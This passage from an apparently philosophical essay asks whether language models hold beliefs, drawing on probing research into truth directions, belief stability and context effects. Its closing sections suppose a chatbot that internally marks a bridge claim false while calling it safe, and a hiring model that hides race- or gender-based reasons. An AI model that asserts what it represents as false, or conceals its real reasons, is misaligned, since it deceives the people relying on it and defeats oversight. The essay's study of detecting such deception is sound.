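which is 0.25 for two values of 0.5 but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. Many properties besides truth reverse when "Yes" becomes "No". Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied the method to pairs such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". They interpret the scores as the model's estimates of truth. But the first sentence is also the more polite and the more widely accepted, and a probe could separate the pair on either ground.

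### Four standards for belief

Because no single test is enough, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: on questions that the model should be able to answer, the state mostly marks true sentences as true and false ones as false.
- Coherence: the state doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true, doesn't change when someone rewords the sentence, and also covers combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
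- Uniformity: the same state does this for cities, medicines, numbers and other topics.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it decides what to write. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, it should give worse advice about going out in the rain.

Herrmann and Levinstein use accuracy where Davidson and Lewis used the principle of charity. Lewis excused mistakes that the speaker's evidence would explain, but Herrmann and Levinstein prefer plain accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, would explain why a model succeeds.

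In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) applied similar standards to 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their sentences covered city locations, uses of medicines and word definitions. Probes that used a single line from false to true did fairly well on the topic they were trained on but transferred poorly to the other two. The researchers' own probe, which used every token in a sentence and fitted separate directions for "true" and "false", transferred better.

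Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured how many independent directions the truth and falsity directions amounted to, and got 1.93. The number would be close to 1 if truth and falsity were two ends of one line. So in these models, information that a sentence is false is more than the absence of information that it is true.

To test whether a model uses a truth direction, researchers pushed its activations along that direction just before the end of a sentence such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia". They then compared the effect on the probability of the correct ending with the effect on a random ending of the same length. On a standardised scale, the difference was 0.439 for their own probe's direction and 0.155 for the simple difference of averages. But the direction from another probe, which had failed to transfer between topics, scored 0.411. So a direction can influence what a model writes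 without being a general marker of truth, and a test of use can't replace a test of uniformity across topics.

### Sentences that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also included sentences about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The ordinary probes often confidently classified these as true or false. Their own probe, fitted with a third direction for "neither", could distinguish all three groups, and they conclude that the models encode a third signal.

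This signal is not evidence that the models recognise truth-value gaps. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count a sentence as "neither" when what the model has learned supports neither the sentence nor its negation. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but it would count as "neither" for a model that had never come across Bissau. In Kripke's construction, by contrast, "undecided" never means "unknown". The third direction might also mark only that a name is unfamiliar.

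In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) distinguished sentences with unfamiliar names from sentences that merely describe nothing real. They added sentences from well-known fiction, such as "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean." They then varied what counted as true and checked how many real truths 21 open models still accepted.

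One version of the experiment put 100 fictional or invented sentences, presented as true, before a question about a real fact. Invented sentences made the typical model retract about half of the true statements about cities that it had previously accepted (51% and 53% for two sets of invented names), while fiction made it retract 27%. For definitions of words, it retracted 49% and 67% after invented sentences and 34% after fiction. Some retractions were understandable. For example, one retracted statement placed Lima in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio, but not of the better-known Lima in Peru.

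In the other version, the researchers retrained a probe with the fictional or invented sentences labelled as true. The typical share of real truths that it stopped classifying as true was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words.

Retraining a probe doesn't change the model, whose activations for "Surat is in India" were the same before and after. The low figures show that a probe can group invented sentences with true ones without misclassifying many of the true ones. They don't show whether the models had steady beliefs behind their unsteady answers, or what happens inside a model after it processes a hundred sentences about places that don't exist.

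### Truth according to the conversation

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how context affects a model's internal state by placing related statements before the one they were probing. In one example, the related statements are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there, and the probed statement is that New York's shortest period of daylight is in June. They used several kinds of probe on four older models, two from the Llama 2 family and two versions of OLMo.

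For Llama-2-7b, one probe gave claims an average probability of 0.50 when no other statement came first. The average rose to 0.78 after statements that supported the claim and fell to 0.24 after statements that contradicted it. The direction this probe found responded to relevant information even though the researchers had trained the probe without context, but it also responded to irrelevant information. An unrelated statement typically moved the score 0.90 times as far as a relevant one, and a string of random characters moved it 1.04 times as far. Irrelevant text had less effect on probes trained with context, for which these ratios were 0.58 and 0.52.

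The researchers then moved the model's representation of the supporting statements towards falsity without changing the text. In Llama-2-13b, the probability of the claims that followed from those statements fell by up to about ten percentage points. The direction therefore seems to play some part in how the model draws conclusions, which is what Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires.

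It is less clear that the direction marks belief. In the later layers of OLMo, the version trained to follow instructions was more sensitive to whether an earlier statement had been affirmed or denied. Schouten and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent what someone has said as true, even against its own assessment. If a user keeps insisting that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe might show that the model's representation of that sentence has moved towards the true end of the direction. The model's belief may have changed, or the representation may track what is true according to this conversation. Similarly, a reader of the Sherlock Holmes stories keeps track of what is true in them and draws conclusions from it without believing that Holmes lived in Baker Street.

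### Whether internal stability predicts behaviour

A belief ought to survive alongside the other things a model believes. Suppose a model gives the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but hasn't ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden". Its belief about Oslo is then the more fragile of the two. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured this fragility in 12 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used a probe to estimate the probability of sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*", where *x* is any other sentence that the model doesn't disbelieve. The stability of a belief *P* is

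(number of *x* for which the probability of *P* given *x* stays above a threshold) / (number of all such *x*)

If *P* stayed above the threshold for 176 out of 200 other sentences, its stability would be 0.88. Average stability was typically 0.88 for beliefs about cities, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words.

The probabilities met all the conditions for coherence exactly in at most 0.21% of sentence pairs, but the typical adjustment needed to make them coherent was only 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for approximate coherence, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. However, the researchers had trained the probe on conditionals labelled according to the same logic they used to define coherence, so some of the coherence may come from the probe rather than the model.

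They then paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability, and had a user challenge each one three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic, the probability of the model's original answer moved more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. The typical difference was only one to three percentage points per challenge, and in 24 of the combinations the margin of error included zero. The measure also counts movement in either direction, even when a model becomes more confident under challenge. The internal measure is probably connected to what the models do, but too weakly to predict how a model will respond to a particular challenge.

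Probes need access to activations, so outside researchers mostly work with openly available models. The newest model in this study dates from March 2025, so these experiments can't show whether current models have more coherent internal states.

### Representing the world and acting on it

Even a clear internal representation might not amount to a belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy each of the main philosophical theories of representation. Depending on the theory, a representation must carry information about something, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection.

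They rely heavily on a small model that other researchers had trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A probe could identify from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This alone doesn't show that the model represented the board, since a powerful enough probe could have computed the position from a record of the moves. But when the researchers edited the supposed representation of a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

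Beliefs also have to guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an influential view on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. For example, Samir believes that the bridge is safe if he wants to reach the quarry unharmed and is disposed to drive over the bridge to get there. On this view, only something with desires can have beliefs, so a model would need goals that its outputs reliably promote. Goldstein and Levinstein think that the behaviour of models in games suggests such goals but doesn't establish them. They conclude that models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether models have robust dispositions to act.

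Models that work as agents, booking travel or repairing software over many steps, give researchers more actions to study than chatbots did. But much of what an agent does depends on its instructions. To show that it has a goal of its own, researchers would need to find something it keeps pursuing when those instructions change.

### Whether an internal state settles what a model means

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a research goal. The log would record a model's beliefs, desires and similar attitudes as it works, with entries such as "believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia: 0.97". A truth probe provides at most the number. To fill in the rest, researchers must already know what the probed sentence expresses for the model and that the number measures belief in it.

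Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes either of these true. Researchers find a truth direction using a finite set of short sentences, so it fits "trew" (true and less than a trillion words long) as well as it fits "true". Having the weights doesn't help decide between them, just as it didn't help with sums too long for the model to process.

Whenever a probe's verdict is wrong, the more ordinary rival interpretations become plausible again. Suppose a model's internal state marks a popular falsehood as true. The model has made a mistake if that state represents truth, but it is right if the state represents what most people accept. The activations are the same either way, so a researcher can't choose between these interpretations without knowing what the state is supposed to represent. Kripke raised the same difficulty about Smith's sums.

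Theories that appeal to selection hold that a state represents whatever training selected it to track. But training selected states that helped the model predict text and earn good ratings. Tracking the truth helps with both, and so does tracking what careful writers accept. Where the truth differs from what those writers accept, training may not have favoured tracking the truth.

Uniformity doesn't settle the question either. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement because a single direction is easier for us to find and use, and they allow that a model could track the truth in a more piecemeal way.

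Probes therefore rule out some interpretations without answering Kripke's challenge. A researcher can test whether a direction tracks truth or something else, such as sentence length, surprise or popularity. An interpreter like Lewis would welcome this evidence, because the best interpretation would then have to fit the model's internal workings as well as its answers. But probes can't rule out a rival that matches truth on every sentence the model can process, because researchers can only probe the model on those sentences.

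### Belief without commitment

Suppose these problems have been solved, and a reliable probe shows the quarry's chatbot marking "The bridge can carry ten tonnes" as false while telling Samir it is true. Samir now has evidence that the answer was insincere, but he has just as much right to complain, since liars are bound by their claims too. If Olga has told drivers to rely on the chatbot, she is responsible for its answer whatever the probe shows.

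A matching internal state wouldn't create a commitment either. In the experiments on stability, the probe read a model's activations while the model processed a sentence in a user's message, before it had replied. Like a juror who silently believes a witness, a model that internally marks a user's sentence as true has not asserted it.

Internal evidence is more useful for judging how well a speaker has met a commitment. If the chatbot had the information that the bridge was too weak, it was not entitled to call the bridge safe, and its mistake was not innocent. A probe might also reveal that a model's stated reasons did not produce its answer. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants and bases its recommendations on race or gender while citing something else. Someone should have to answer for the hidden reason as well as the stated one, but people can't challenge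 a reason they don't know about.

But activations don't show who is accountable for what a chatbot says. Olga has one chatbot on the quarry's telephone and another in staff training. Given the same conversation, the two would have the same activations, but she has told drivers to rely on only one of them.
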